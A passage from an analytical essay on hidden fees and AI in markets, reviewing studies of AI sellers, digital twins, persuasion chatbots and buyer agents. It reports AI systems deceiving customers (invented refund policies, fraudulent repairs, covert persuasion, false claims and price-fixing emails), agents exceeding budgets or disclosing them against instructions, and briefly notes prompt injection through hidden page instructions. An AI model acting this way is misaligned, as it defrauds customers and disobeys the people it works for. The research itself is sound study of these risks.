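Arora and colleagues call the rigged set of packages a booby trap. Buyers can see which groups each package draws on, but not which groups are bad. To find the trap, they have to look for a set of packages that draw on the same set of groups more often than chance would produce. If the bad loans came from just 20 groups, buyers would soon notice the same groups appearing together. In a much larger market with many bad groups, the seller can spread the overlap so thinly that no small part of the pattern looks odd.

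A buyer with unlimited computing power could try every set of groups, but there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose even 20 groups from 1,000. Computer scientists call the task of finding such a pattern the *densest subgraph problem*. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can distinguish a well-hidden trap from a random arrangement.

They measure the damage by the *lemon cost*, which is how much the expected payout falls when the seller has the largest possible number of bad groups instead of none, and arranges them to its own advantage. Suppose this cost is n when buyers hold the loans directly. The table applies their formulas, leaving out constants, to a market with four times as many loan groups as packages and 10,000 loans in each package:

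| What buyers hold | Buyers can rule out a trap | Buyers can't detect a trap |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Packages that pay all or nothing | 0.04n | 2n |
| Packages where the seller takes the first losses | 0.0004n | 0.02n |

Packaging spreads the bad loans around, which protects buyers who can check the arrangement, but those who can't are worse off with all-or-nothing packages than they would be holding the loans directly. For packages made out of other all-or-nothing packages, the cost can rise from almost nothing to half of what the loans were expected to pay.

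Simpler contracts limit buyers' losses more reliably than clever buyers do. When the seller takes the first losses and the payout falls gradually instead of dropping to zero, hidden bad loans do much less harm. Arora and colleagues also suggest designs that, in their simple model, resist tampering. Buyers can protect themselves by assuming the worst and paying less, or by refusing to buy, but then honest sellers lose sales.

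An honest rival has no simple solution, because it can't easily prove that its packages contain no trap. Publishing every transaction doesn't solve the problem either, because regulators may still be unable to find a trap before the loans default. In some versions of the model, they can't prove even afterwards that one existed.

### The hardness assumption in 2026

Nobody has proved that finding a hidden dense pattern is hard. Arora and colleagues based their assumption that it is on the failure of the best algorithms of the time. Much of the later evidence for assumptions of this kind comes from the *low-degree method*, in which researchers check whether they can distinguish a rigged graph from a random one using statistics built from small pieces of the graph, such as counts of triangles. If they can't, they take this as a sign that no fast algorithm can.

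That inference is now less secure. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructs rigged graphs in which every small set of possible connections looks exactly as it would in a random graph. A fast test can still recognise them, even with a small share of the connections scrambled. The low-degree method would have classified them as hard to detect.

Mao's test exploits an algebraic pattern that Mao built into the graphs using an error-correcting code. A randomly placed cluster of bad loans has no such pattern, so the test does not provide a way to find booby traps. Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, still list hidden dense subgraphs among the problems where the low-degree method has correctly predicted what efficient algorithms can do. They also prove that for some sparse, tree-like hidden patterns, if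 low-degree statistics fail, no test of any kind works once the data is noisy. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) reports matching upper and lower limits on what low-degree methods can achieve for a closely related dense-pattern problem.

The assumption therefore seems to have survived to November 2026, though with weaker general support than a year earlier. It could fail gradually. Arora and colleagues note that any improvement in algorithms would reduce the size of the trap a seller could hide, which would lower the lemon cost.

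If the assumption holds, it applies to AI systems as well as to people. A buyer's AI could check small portfolios that a person could not, but large ones would be as hard for it as for any other computer. The seller has an advantage because it built the trap, even if it is no better than the buyer at finding one.

### Steering people with trained adversaries

These results all assume that the stronger side knows the rule the weaker side follows. Nobody has a complete description of how people choose, but an AI system can learn an approximate one from data. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether an approximate description is enough to influence people's decisions.

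Researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game from what had happened earlier in the game. They then trained a second AI system, the adversary, to steer the choices of players simulated by the first network. Finally, real people played against the adversary.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | Its aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two boxes, over and over | Which boxes held a reward on each turn | Get people to choose a particular box | They chose it about 70% of the time |
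| Press a button for one symbol but not for another | The order of the symbols | Cause mistakes | Almost 25% more mistakes than with a random order |
| Invest money with a trustee over several rounds | How much the trustee paid back | Earn as much as possible or, in another version, share the money evenly | The adversary achieved both aims |

The adversary in the first game had to put rewards in both boxes equally often, so it could favour one box only by timing the rewards. A reward in the other box did little to attract people if it came on a turn when they were unlikely to look there. Standard economic models would probably fail to capture this influence, because both boxes contained the same number of rewards overall.

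These experiments come closest to showing what an AI seller might do to real customers, but the games were short and artificial, and only the investment game resembled a sale. The adversary also needed records of many people playing the same game. A shop copying the method would need comparable data on how customers respond to its offers, which a large online retailer might well have.

The players had simple defences. An investor could keep all their money by not investing, so the trustee had to pay back enough to keep them investing. In the box game, anyone who chose by tossing a coin would have collected half of all the rewards on average, and the adversary could not have steered them toward either box.

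## How AI sellers read, persuade and treat buyers

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each game. A shop is more likely to give customer records and a few lines of instructions to a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how well such models predict individual people, how much they can change people's choices, and how honestly they treat buyers who know less than the models do.

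### Predicting one person's choices

Some companies offer *digital twins*, language models that imitate particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each person and their twin then answered the same new questions, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between their answers, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

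| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model's 75% accuracy is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers score. The questionnaire, which took people almost two and a half hours, did not detectably improve accuracy over age, income and similar facts alone. It did improve the correlation, which matters more to a seller because it reflects how well the model can distinguish one customer from another.

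A seller can profit from even a weak prediction of which buyers are naive. In the running example, a quarter of buyers are naive. Suppose a seller has a score that sorts buyers into two equal groups and has a correlation of 0.2 with being naive. About 34% of the high-scoring group and 16% of the low-scoring group are naive. If no rival has the score, the seller earns about 170 per 100 buyers, compared with 750 if it could recognise every naive buyer.

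Peng and colleagues found that the twins were too rational, which is a particular problem for a seller trying to predict buyers' mistakes, though newer models may do better. The study did not test whether twins can predict who will overlook a fee.

Sellers may not need a special questionnaire to build these twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that loyalty schemes, customer databases and repeat surveys hold enough information to build twins that are about as good. Its evidence comes from a German household survey, though, not from shopping.

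Models also adjust their guesses to fit broad types of customer. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models chose between hotel rooms, and their choices implied how much they would pay for each feature. They would pay much more when told to act as a business traveller and generally less when told to act as a student. A hotel could set prices this way, but it would be relying on stereotypes and would misjudge customers who don't fit them, such as students with rich parents.

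A seller can also haggle to find out what a buyer will pay. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), where models bargained with each other, the most successful sellers opened far above cost and lowered their price in measured steps. Buyers did badly when they conceded quickly, because this revealed how much they would pay. Suppose three buyers value a product at 150, 130 and 110, and it costs 100 to supply. The best single price is 130, which earns a profit of 60 from two buyers. A seller who opens at 150 and comes down by 20 at a time earns 90 if each buyer accepts the first price at or below their value. If all three hold out for 110, the seller earns only 30.

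### Persuading people to choose a product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software had secretly chosen a random fifth of the books on offer as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

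| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

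Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the shop told the chatbot to persuade. Of the people it then tried to persuade who were not warned, only 22% noticed any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot also tried to hide what it was doing. The five models did not differ significantly, so a shop could probably get a similar result from any of them.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and talked down the others, adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. That link may not be causal, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each customer. They rarely made up facts outright.

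The share of people choosing sponsored books was 6 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is fairly rough because the researchers recruited the two groups about two weeks apart, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 points. Even a reduction that large would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the share on the search page.

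It is less clear whether the customers lost anything. Each could keep the chosen book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept the book whether or not a chatbot had tried to persuade them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. So the chatbots steered people between books they seemed to like about equally. The study didn't test whether a chatbot can sell someone an expensive product they don't need. Participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

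A firm with a hidden fee still benefits when advisers steer customers to its product. In Murooka's model, hidden fees fund advisers' commissions, and those commissions would bring in more sales if an AI adviser could move almost 40% of customers to whichever product paid the highest commission.

Luo and co-authors (2019), cited in *Selling in the Wild* (2026), found that people bought less when a seller told them early on that they were talking to an AI. European Union rules on disclosing this have applied since August 2026. *Selling in the Wild* is a randomised trial of AI sales agents on live websites that measures honesty and customer welfare as well as revenue. Auditors reviewed thousands of conversations without knowing which kind of seller had produced them. These checks matter because a chatbot may sell more either by pressuring customers or by answering their questions well.

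### When only the seller knows what the buyer needs

A mechanic knows whether a car needs a new gearbox or a new fuse, but the owner often can't tell, even after paying for the repair. Economists call such services *credence goods*. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 as both sellers and buyers.

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has either a large or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. A thorough repair costs the seller 6 and fixes both kinds of problem, while a quick repair costs 2 and fixes only small ones. Sellers announce a price for each type of repair. A buyer gains 10 if the repair works and nothing if it fails, but pays either way. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

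A dishonest seller can do a quick repair on a large problem and charge for a thorough one. This saves the seller 4 but leaves the buyer 10 worse off. Competition can return the 4 to buyers through lower prices, but the other 6 is waste.

If buyers understand all this, they expect to gain 5 on average from a quick repair, since it works half the time. So they will pay up to 3, which leaves them with 2, slightly more than they get by staying out. Theory predicts that sellers will charge 3 and always cheat.

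When Erlei and Meub ran the market for a single round and told sellers to care only about their own earnings, the sellers planned to cheat every time. Their prices were also too high, and no buyer traded with them. When sellers were legally required to fix the buyer's problem, every buyer entered the market, but sellers still charged for thorough repairs when they did quick ones.

Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most buyers took part without any such duty. The table compares these markets with earlier ones in which people played both roles, from an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011):

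| What buyers could check | Large problems given a quick repair: people | AI | Average price: people | AI | Buyer's earnings per round: people | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 100% | 5.35 | 3.95 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| Which seller they had used before | 64% | 100% | 5.80 | 4.11 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Which repair they received | 53% | 97% | 5.19 | 2.67 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| Both | 36% | 100% | 5.58 | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.29 |

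The AI sellers cheated at almost every opportunity, but they charged between a quarter and a half less than people did. Erlei and Meub emphasise that AI buyers usually earned more than AI sellers. Compared with human buyers, though, they earned more in only one of these four settings. (When sellers had no stated objective, buyers did better than people in three settings out of four, although those sellers cheated nearly as often.)

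Buyers in the first row seem to have been partly lucky. Sellers who always do the quick repair fix only small problems, which should be about half of the total, but the reported prices and earnings imply that 69% of repairs worked. If 50% had worked, the average buyer would have earned about 1.2, the same as in the human market. In the other three settings, the same correction brings buyers' earnings to within about 20% of the human figure. Lower prices therefore seem to have roughly made up for the extra fraud without leaving buyers better off.

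In the second row, AI buyers earned 0.87 a round, when they could have earned 1.6 by staying out of the market. They could recognise the sellers who had cheated them, but kept buying from them because their prices were low.

Buyers also ignored the incentives that prices created for sellers. Suppose a buyer can see which repair they received. A seller who charges 3 for the quick repair and 7 for the thorough one earns 1 on either, so it has no reason to cheat. A seller who charges 4 and 7 earns 2 on the quick repair and 1 on the thorough one. In the single-round version, sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average, and every buyer traded with them.

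Human buyers may be more wary than the GPT-5.1 buyers and might avoid the sellers that those buyers kept returning to. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found in an experiment with people that buyers trusted AI sellers less than human ones unless they could see the AI's objective. Well-meaning human sellers could win customers from selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI with a visible objective.

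The AI sellers' behaviour may not carry over exactly either. The instructions called them "Player A", avoided moral language and told them to find a strategy for the game, so they may have treated cheating as an ordinary move. But the people in the earlier experiment were also playing a laboratory game, and they still cheated less.

### Denying what a customer is owed

A chatbot that wrongly tells a customer they can't have a refund may be lying or may not know the rules. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates the two with a test called KnownLieBench. A model first answers, with no customer present, whether a person is entitled to something such as a refund, a returned deposit or a cancelled subscription. If it answers correctly, it then deals with a simulated customer who requests the same thing.

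In one version, the model's private instructions say that the company would benefit from a different outcome but do not mention lying. In another, they tell the model to deny the claim and give a false reason. The table shows how often some of the 18 models made false claims to customers who were in the right, averaged over customers with different levels of trust:

| Model | Company would benefit | Told to lie |
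|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 | about 25% | about 69% |

Some models refused to lie even when directly ordered to, others lied mainly when told to, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied for the company's benefit without being asked. In most types of dispute, the usual lie was an invented company policy.

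The models did not lie more to trusting customers, but those customers caught fewer of the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without being told to, customers who started with little trust caught 72% of the lies, and those who started with a lot caught 32%. The researchers designed these simulated customers to check less when they trusted more, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many lies real people would catch. The models' willingness to lie is more likely to carry over to real use, because the cases follow real laws and company policies and resemble work that chatbots already do.

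This kind of lie can raise the maximum fee, a_max, because a company can charge more when its chatbot talks customers out of the refunds and cancellations that would otherwise offset the extra revenue.

A model may be honest about refunds and still bluff about prices. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models bargain when one side didn't know the other's costs or valuation. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five models tested, though its successor almost never lied in KnownLieBench. In one case, Opus 4.7 overstated its lowest acceptable price by about $1. People often bluff like this when haggling, and a buyer who expects it loses little. A false statement about a refund policy is worse because customers normally take it as fact.

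### A year of running vending machines

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Their instructions were to run the business profitably and did not mention honesty or deception. The systems competed for the same customers and could email each other to trade stock or share information.

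Of the 2,583 emails the models sent, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. About two-thirds of these emails made factual claims that the simulation's records contradicted. In 137 cases, a model made a false statement about a payment that it could have checked in its bank records. In 73% of those cases, it had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Where the sender's reasoning was available, it confirmed a bad intention behind only 15% of the offending emails, mainly those about fixing prices, and behind none of the false factual claims. Many of the false claims may have been careless, but the reasoning records were summaries and could have left out an intention.

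The study found no sign that stronger models targeted weaker ones. A sender's advantage over the recipient, measured by the profit each model made running a business alone, did not predict bad conduct, and neither did the sender's own rank. This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoners automatically exploit worse ones, though the comparison covers only 12 models and the estimates are imprecise. A model was more likely to send a bad email if it had recently received one from the same business.

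The emails went to other AI-run businesses, so they don't show how the models would treat customers. But about a fifth of the bad emails proposed or hinted at fixing prices, which would hurt customers indirectly. Sellers who agree on prices can also keep hidden profits that competition would otherwise return to buyers.

### What comes from the instructions and what from the model

Salvi and colleagues' chatbots described all books neutrally until the shop told them to persuade, so the instruction caused most of the effect. In the repair market, GPT-5.1 sellers committed fraud without any such instruction. Sellers given no objective used the quick repair on between 87% and 100% of large problems, almost as often as sellers told to be selfish. When Erlei and Meub told them to care only about fairness, the share fell below 5%.

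A firm might not choose the fair instruction, because selfish sellers earned more when buyers couldn't see which repair they had received. They made at least 1.31 a round, while fair sellers made at most 0.93. Fair sellers earned more than selfish ones when buyers could see the repair, with 0.85 against 0.54, or 1.15 against 0.85 if buyers could also recognise sellers. But all four sellers in each market had the same instruction, so the results don't show whether one selfish seller could have taken customers from three fair ones.

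Ordinary business language can change a model's judgment. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review reports of possible safety problems at an imaginary manufacturer. In each report, a company expert played the problem down. Some models also received a paragraph that made profit their main objective but warned them not to miss serious risks. This paragraph raised the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. The share recommending telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

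In a follow-up with four models, asking for "sound business judgment" had almost as much effect as asking for profit, while an instruction to put safety first changed almost nothing. The models also differed widely. The profit paragraph had no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 but raised o4-mini's rate of accepting reassurance by about 21 points. Because So's experiment had no buyers, it is more relevant to how a company's AI might handle evidence that customers misunderstand a fee than to how it would talk to those customers.

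*DecepEval* (2026) gave nine leading models professional tasks with and without inducements to deceive, such as pressure or a conflict of interest. The inducements increased deception even in models that rarely deceived without them.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tried to make honesty profitable by lowering an AI merchant's reputation score when it made things up. The worst offenders alternated between honesty and invention. They became consistently honest when the researchers added a short note, shown only after a merchant's score had fallen, asking it to reconsider whatever might have lost it sales. Merchants given a note that spelled out the honesty rule were honest even when lying carried no penalty, so they were following an instruction rather than responding to the penalty. A firm that profits from lies has little reason to give its AI merchant that instruction.

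## Whether AI agents protect the people who buy through them

A *buyer agent* is an AI system that searches, advises, negotiates or acts for a buyer. In principle, it could make any naive buyer sophisticated. In the running example, where a quarter of buyers are naive, an agent could read every clause and avoid the fee on time, which would cut what its naive user pays from 130 to 90. If nobody can avoid the fee, the agent can add it to the headline price and compare sellers on the total. It could also ask its user every month whether to renew each subscription, which would save a lot of money for people who keep paying only because they have forgotten about their subscriptions.

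An agent can do less for people who mispredict their own self-control. The borrower in the earlier loan example might tell an agent to make the first payment on time. But when the payment is due, they will want to defer it, and they can tell the agent to do that instead. The agent prevents the loss only if the borrower can't override the original instruction.

### Finding the cheaper total

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites an experiment in which an assistant helped real buyers deal with fees added at checkout. Lu, Markovits, Miller and Van Loo (2025) gave 1,608 people $15 each to buy gift cards in an online marketplace. Some people saw the full price from the start, while others saw part of it only later. Revealing fees late raised the average price people paid for the same card by up to 13%. Some participants also had an automated assistant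 that told them when an identical card was available for less and linked to it. The assistant reduced the frequency of overpayment by 63%.

The assistant also reversed the sellers' incentives. Without it, sellers earned most by adding fees late, as StubHub did, but with it they would have earned more by showing the full price upfront.

Gift cards are an easy case, though, because identical cards differ only in price. An assistant comparing bank accounts has to predict how often its user will go overdrawn. Participants also trusted the marketplace less when sellers added fees late, and the assistant somewhat worsened this loss of trust. Marketplaces may therefore not welcome such tools.

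### A car-hire market with six AI sellers

An assistant that avoids fees takes income from sellers, who can then change their prices and terms. Huang and Xiao simulated this in a car-hire market where language models played the customers, their assistants and six rental companies.

Each customer has a day of errands that require a car. The companies list a daily rate of about $70, although each rental costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees:

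- A refuelling fee of up to $15 falls due if the tank is less than seven-eighths full when the customer returns the car. Only the customer can avoid it, by spending a free hour at a petrol station.
- An add-on costs up to $12, and the companies tick its box in advance. The customer or an assistant can cancel it online before a deadline that appears deep in a twenty-clause agreement.

A customer who fails to get a car pays $120 for taxis. The companies can change their rates and fees, move the fees to a less visible part of the contract, or make cancelling harder. They can also earn a transparency badge by listing both fees openly and not obstructing cancellation.

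Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao tested the simulated customers. The customers opened the contract on 83% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised the cancellation rate to 97%, and one that could only give advice and reminders raised it to 93%. These customers therefore needed more help with cancelling than with reading the contract. The assistants also made sure their users booked a car, while customers without an assistant ended up with no car on about one day in six.

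Huang and Xiao then ran thirty markets of 200 customers, giving half the customers in each an assistant. They compared each market with a copy in which nobody had one. In further copies, customers had assistants but companies could not change their prices or terms. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when companies could not respond and $8.70 when they could. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car instead of paying for taxis. Companies can take back the savings on fees by raising the daily rate, but they have no reason to stop customers from completing a booking.

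### Why people without agents were expected to pay

In the basic model, customers who pay a fee subsidise those who avoid it. Suppose the add-on brings in $10 per customer, and half of the customers stop paying for it because they have assistants. Companies that were only breaking even must then raise the daily rate by $5 for everyone, so people without assistants pay the extra $5 as well as the add-on.

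Huang and Xiao also made a more detailed forecast, using a simpler simulation in which customers, assistants and companies all followed fixed rules. The table compares it with the results of the main simulation:

| Dollars per day | Forecast | Main simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Users' saving on the first day | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Users' saving after companies adapted | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Rise in the daily rate | 9.6 | 4.4 |
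| Extra cost to people without assistants | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The companies raised the daily rate, as expected, but they also cut their fees, and about a fifth of the time they charged none. The share of rentals on which people without assistants paid for the add-on therefore fell by 30 percentage points. At the maximum price of $12, this saved them an average of $3.60 per rental, which offset most of the $4.40 increase in the daily rate.

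The estimated cost of $0.38 a day to people without assistants has a margin of error of $0.94, so the simulation rules out a large cost but not one of a dollar a day. The result also varied between batches of markets. In the ten markets Huang and Xiao originally planned, people without assistants paid $1.71 more, with a margin of $1.61. In the twenty they added later, these people paid $0.28 less, with a margin of $1.14.

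### Why the result depends on the sellers

Huang and Xiao also ran versions of the market with different sellers or customers. People without assistants tended to do worse in versions where they had been paying higher fees before assistants arrived:

| Version of the market | Fees paid beforehand, dollars per day | Change in cost for people without assistants |
|---|---|---|
| AI sellers, customers who don't read contracts | 14.6 | +5.6 |
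| Everyone follows fixed rules (the forecast) | 12.7 | +3.6 |
| Main simulation | 12.7 | +0.4 |
| Pricing software sets the fees | 2–6 | −2.6 |
| Different AI model for the sellers | 2–6 | −2.7 |
| Different AI model for everyone | 2–6 | −4.7 |

Only the increase of 3.6 and the fall of 4.7 are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

The sellers' behaviour depended heavily on which AI model played them. All the companies had software that recommended fees based on how many customers paid them, but the sellers in the main simulation often ignored it. When Huang and Xiao replaced the sellers' model and changed nothing else, the new sellers mostly followed the software and charged no fees 87% of the time.

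In six markets, Huang and Xiao told the original sellers that the software's fees would be binding. Companies then charged no fees 89% of the time, up from 19%. The assistants saved their users $5.10 a day instead of $10.40, because there were few fees left to avoid.

The simulated customers also read contracts unusually often. They read the contract on 83% of days, whereas Bakos and co-authors (2014), cited by Huang and Xiao, found that at most 1% of real online shoppers opened a licence agreement. On average, 5.6 of the six companies held the transparency badge. The badge was worth about $6.50 to a customer, but a company gains much less from it if few people look for it. When the AI sellers faced customers who did not read, they obstructed cancellation at half of the storefronts. Real customers are probably more like these customers than those in the main simulation, so they may be less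 safe than the main result suggests.

### When the customer has to phone

A company can defeat these assistants by accepting cancellations only by phone. The assistants can act on a website but can't make the call, so the share of add-ons cancelled in time falls from 97% to 13%. Few companies did this in the main simulation, where they would have lost the badge for it.

Rules that make cancelling as easy as signing up, such as New York City's, would help people who buy through agents. An agent remembers to cancel but needs a way to do it online. Some agents may be able to make phone calls, but a company could insist on speaking to the account holder.

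### Bargaining with a weaker agent

All the assistants in the car-hire market used the same model. In practice, some people will have better agents than others, and sellers will have agents too.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees traded belongings with one another through its Claude models in December 2025. The models interviewed each person for less than ten minutes and then bargained without consulting them again. In the one market whose deals were carried out with real goods, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of these, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

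Sellers using Opus as their agent earned $2.68 more for the same item than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers using Haiku. The average price was about $20, so having Haiku, the weaker agent, cost people roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

People did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so people could not make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

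The participants were colleagues trading small items, and Anthropic did not intend the market to be adversarial. But people who can't tell that their agent is weak have little reason to replace it, and this is likely also true when they buy from companies.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. The table compares prices when one side had a weaker model with prices when both sides had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test:

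| Weaker model | Price when the buyer had it | Price when the seller had it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% higher | 6.9% lower |

Buyers lost less than sellers partly because they had less to lose. Even a buyer with a strong agent got only about 6% off the retail price from a strong seller. Still, 2% of the price of a $30,000 car is $600.

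Some agents also went over their user's budget, Qwen2.5-7B in about 12% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 2.7%. Several buyer agents told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to, and then paid more than the retail price. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Sellers can therefore charge people according to what they can afford without collecting any data, because the buyer's own agent reveals it.

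The models in this test are now old, and the stronger ones never paid more than the retail price. Newer buying agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but newer selling agents will also bargain better.

### When a better search raises prices

An agent can make a product easier to check, or it can check things that a buyer could not have found out before. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) show in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* that these two improvements can have opposite effects on buyers.

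Cheaper checks help buyers when prices are fixed. They also help when sellers can change their prices, though Lucier and colleagues prove this only for markets where all the sellers that buyers still consider are alike. More detailed checks can leave buyers worse off, because each buyer then has fewer suitable sellers to choose between.

Suppose two caterers have no costs, and each has a 50% chance of suiting a particular customer. The customer values a suitable caterer at 100 and an unsuitable one at nothing. If nobody can tell in advance which one is suitable, the caterers look identical, so competition drives the price to zero and the customer gains 50 on average.

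Now suppose an agent can find out in advance. A caterer is the only suitable one for a quarter of customers. By always charging 100 and selling only to them, it can earn 25 per customer, averaged over all customers. Competition can't push its profit below that.

| | Agent can't check suitability | Agent can check suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting a suitable caterer | 50% | 75% |
| Total value created | 50 | 75 |
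| The two caterers' profit | 0 | 50 |
| Customer's gain | 50 | 25 |

The agent finds better matches, but the caterers take more than the matches add, leaving buyers worse off. An agent that reveals hidden fees instead increases competition, because it makes sellers easier to compare. Buyers may therefore gain more from agents in markets for standard products, such as bank accounts, than in markets where they need something specific.

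Agents can also affect people who don't use them. Delaprez and Hortaçsu (2026), cited by Huang and Xiao, study two sellers that each charge everyone the same price. When some customers let a language model choose for them, the price changes for everyone, which shifts gains between those who delegate and those who don't. In a simulation by Abdelghany and Abdelghany (2026), also cited there, airlines earned money from late fees only on customers who still booked for themselves.

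### Sellers and platforms that learn an agent's habits

Agents have biases of their own. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides and found that consumers did reasonably well, especially when the system gave their agents the three best matches. But according to Affonso, the agents favoured the first offer they received, so a seller gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality.

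Affonso simulated what happens when a shopping platform and six sellers learn to exploit such biases by trial and error. The agent gives each product a score U that rises with quality, falls with price and gets a boost from things like a high position or a badge. Its chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U. If the agent is choosing between two otherwise identical products, a boost of 1.2 makes it choose the boosted one 77% of the time.

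| Who learns | Change in buyers' average gain |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The platform learned to rank products by how much sellers paid for a good position, and sellers learned to write descriptions that appealed to the agent. When the platform still ranked by quality, these descriptions helped buyers slightly, because better sellers had higher profit margins and invested more in their descriptions. The descriptions harmed buyers only when the platform ignored quality. The platform and the sellers never communicated, so a competition authority would have no agreement to prosecute.

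The agent in this simulation was a fixed formula, with biases based on tests of earlier language models. The harm disappeared when Affonso removed the biases, so better agents could prevent it. Companies that make agents would also have some reason to fix biases that sellers were exploiting, but Affonso's simulated agent never changed in response to sellers.

A single trick could mislead many buyers who use the same AI agent, because every copy of an agent tends to make the same mistake, while people make different ones. If half of all buyers used one agent, and a seller found a page design that hid a fee from it, all of those buyers would be unaware of the fee.

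Such a page could use the same methods that work on people, such as pre-ticked boxes or a long series of confirmation screens. It could also contain instructions, unnoticed by people, for the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. Anthropic mentions this technique, called *prompt injection*, as a risk for markets like the one in Project Deal. Ersoy and co-authors (2025) and Shi and co-authors (2026), both cited by Huang and Xiao, are among the researchers who have started to test how agents cope with deceptive pages.

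### Shops that keep agents out

A shop can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a federal judge banned the assistant from Amazon accounts, but an appeals court soon paused the ban and overturned it on 4 August.

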